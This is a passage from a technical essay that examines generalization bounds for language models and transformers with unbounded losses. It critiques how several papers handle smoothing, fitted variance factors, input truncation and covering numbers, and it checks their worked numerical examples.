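In their example, V = 50,000, each parameter takes 3 bits, C is about 1/9 and Σ is about 0.1. With α = 0.1, ΔC + Σ√C is 1.5 nats, whereas the Hoeffding-type penalty would be 3.1. They optimise α, which gives approximately C/(1 + C), or 0.1 here. The complete bound on the smoothed and rounded model's risk exceeds the original model's training loss by

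- C ln V = 1.2 nats for the model's size and the vocabulary;
- √(2C) = 0.47 for smoothing;
- Σ√C = 0.03 for the variation of the losses;
- about 0.1 for rounding the weights.

The total is about 1.8 nats. Adding the training loss of around 2 nats gives a bound of around 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for guessing. This bound is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 12.12 bits (8.4 nats), which covered new documents.

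Finzi and colleagues call the √(2C) term pessimistic and suggest that a more sophisticated treatment of the unbounded loss might remove it. Their own proof nearly does so. Just before its last step, the smoothing term is (1 + C)ln(1 + C) − C ln C, which for small C is about C(1 + ln(1/C)). At C = 0.001 this is 0.008, while √(2C) is 0.045. In the example, keeping the exact expression lowers the smoothing term from 0.47 to 0.36 and the total to 1.7. With the exact expression, the variation term dominates for very small C, because text is never fully predictable and the variation term shrinks only like √C.

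They also evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models, with weights rounded to 4 bits. Σ fell roughly as 0.27 + 8337·N^(−0.54), where N is the number of parameters, which gives 0.39 for a billion parameters. The bound improved with model size. To save computation, they evaluated only 10,000 tokens and used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the difference from the full training set. This step also needs a bounded loss, so it is valid for smoothed losses but not for the raw losses in their theorem.

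### Fitting a variance factor to observed losses

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) measures the tail without bounding the loss by design. It studies small transformers that learn functions of 20 binary inputs from 8,192 examples. Its PAC-Bayes bound assumes that the squared error is sub-Gaussian with variance factor Σ², where Σ has a different meaning than it did earlier.

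To find Σ, they trained networks on several functions and computed the MGF of the validation losses. They then looked for the smallest standard deviation for which a centred Gaussian's MGF lies above it. The results were between 0.01 and 0.1, and they used 0.01, the most favourable value, in the bound. One term of the bound is proportional to Σ/√m, where m is the number of examples, so keeping that term the same with Σ = 0.1 would require 819,200 examples, when there are only 1,048,576 possible inputs.

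A fit of this kind always returns a finite variance factor, because the MGF of a finite sample is always finite. The Gaussian NLL with κ = 1, for example, has variance ½ but no finite variance factor. In a sample of 10,000, the largest loss is typically 7.4 above the mean, which alone forces the fitted variance factor to be at least 7.4²/(2 ln 10,000), about 3. In a sample of a million, this lower bound is about 5. Each fitted value looks reasonable, but the values keep growing with the sample size.

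The fit can underestimate Σ even when the loss is bounded. Suppose a network has squared error 1 on one of the 1,048,576 inputs and 0 on the rest. A validation set of 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing that input, in which case the fitted Σ is 0. The true value is 0.19, larger than any value Lintilhac and Shaikh found.

They also give an argument that doesn't depend on measurement. The inputs are binary and the trained network's weights have bounded norm, so its loss is bounded and Hoeffding's lemma applies. This shows that a finite Σ exists for the trained network, but it doesn't support the value 0.01.

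Another problem is that the PAC-Bayes step needs an MGF bound averaged over the prior, but Lintilhac and Shaikh state and measure the condition only for trained networks. Their divergence term corresponds to a Gaussian prior, which also includes networks with arbitrarily large weights. When several weight matrices grow together, the squared error grows faster than the square of their size, so the average is infinite at every temperature. Clipping or a bounded set of hypotheses would work here too, but the variance factor would then have to cover all the networks in the prior.

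Some training methods also use measured tails. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (TMLR, 2024) trains networks by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound for an unbounded loss, and estimates the constant in its one-sided moment condition from the training data. A poor estimate can invalidate the reported bound without harming the trained network, whose accuracy we can test separately. The later bound of Casado and colleagues doesn't need a single constant that holds for every hypothesis, but we still have to supply the log-MGF.

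### When a measurement is enough

An upper bound on the risk needs only the lower tail of the loss, and for this tail the theorem needs the MGF of R(w) − ℓ. For t > 0, this MGF is the mean of exp(−tℓ) multiplied by exp(tR(w)). If the loss is nonnegative, exp(−tℓ) lies between 0 and 1, so a sample estimates its mean reliably. But exp(tR(w)) depends on the unknown risk R(w) that we want to bound.

No estimator can give a valid measurement of the risk without some restriction on the tail of the loss distribution. If we take any distribution of losses and, with probability 1/(100n), replace the loss with an enormous value, a sample of n losses is unchanged about 99% of the time, but the risk can be as large as we like.

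We can assume a family of distributions. If the residual is Gaussian, for example, only its variance is unknown, and a chi-square confidence interval bounds the variance. The interval's failure probability then counts towards the total δ. If the inputs form a small finite set with known probabilities, we can instead calculate the MGF exactly. In the experiment of Lintilhac and Shaikh, this would take about a million evaluations of a small network.

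The other possibility is to bound the loss by design and then measure its variance. Finzi and colleagues do this for dependent tokens. For independent examples and a fixed hypothesis, an inequality that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009 gives, for a loss with range b and sample variance V̂,

R(w) − R̂(w) ≤ √(2V̂ ln(2/δ)/n) + 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the clipped Gaussian NLL with b = 14.5, V̂ = ½, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right side is 0.032. Bernstein's inequality with the variance known gives 0.019. Both need the clipping bias if the aim is to bound the original loss.

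If the measurement uses separate validation data, the same inequality bounds the risk from the validation loss, without any PAC-Bayes theorem. A bound with a complexity term is then useful mainly for explaining why the network generalises.

### Transformers with sub-Gaussian inputs

*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* places its assumption on the inputs, each of which is a matrix X with T rows, one per token, and d columns. The paper rescales any matrix whose norm exceeds M to norm M before training. The rescaling matters mostly for continuous inputs such as image patches, because a fixed table of token vectors is already bounded.

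The paper assumes that the norm of X, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds u with probability at most (T + d)exp(−u²/(2ν²)). It defines ν as the larger of the spectral norms of E[XᵀX] and E[XXᵀ]. This ν scales with the square of the data, while the norm scales linearly, so changing the units can make the assumption false. For example, if T = d = 100 and the entries are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 0.1, then ν = 1. The assumption bounds the probability that the norm exceeds 10 below 10⁻¹⁹, but the true probability is about one half. Treating ν as a separate tail parameter avoids this problem.

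The theorems bound the expected excess risk by a complexity term and a truncation error of order exp(−M²/(2ν²)). They omit a factor of M² + 2ν² that appears in the truncation error in the proof. Making the exponential tail smaller than 1/n requires M of about ν√(2 ln(n(T + d))), so the paper recommends M of order √(ln n). This rate describes how M grows with n, but M can be large even when n is small. With 1,000 tokens and 1,000 independent standard Gaussian coordinates for each, a typical input has norm 1,000.

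For the norm-based theorems, the paper's proof does not support its claim that the complexity term grows like log M. The term depends on the covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within a resolution η. The proof bounds the logarithm of this number by γ³/η², where γ depends on the weight and input norms. The bound in the theorems then contains a second logarithm. Without it, the complexity term grows like a power of M, and the best choice of η gives a rate of about n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, instead of the stated rate of about 1/n.

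The truncation does not cause the slower rate, since a power of M is still only a power of ln n. The paper's other covering bound, based on the ranks of the weight matrices, does grow like log M and is compatible with the faster rate. For a single-layer network, the factor in front contains the input limit, so it grows in proportion to M. With the squared error, the Lipschitz constant grows with M too, although the theorem assumes one constant for every M. The multi-layer network avoids both effects because it normalises its final representation, which bounds its output by design.
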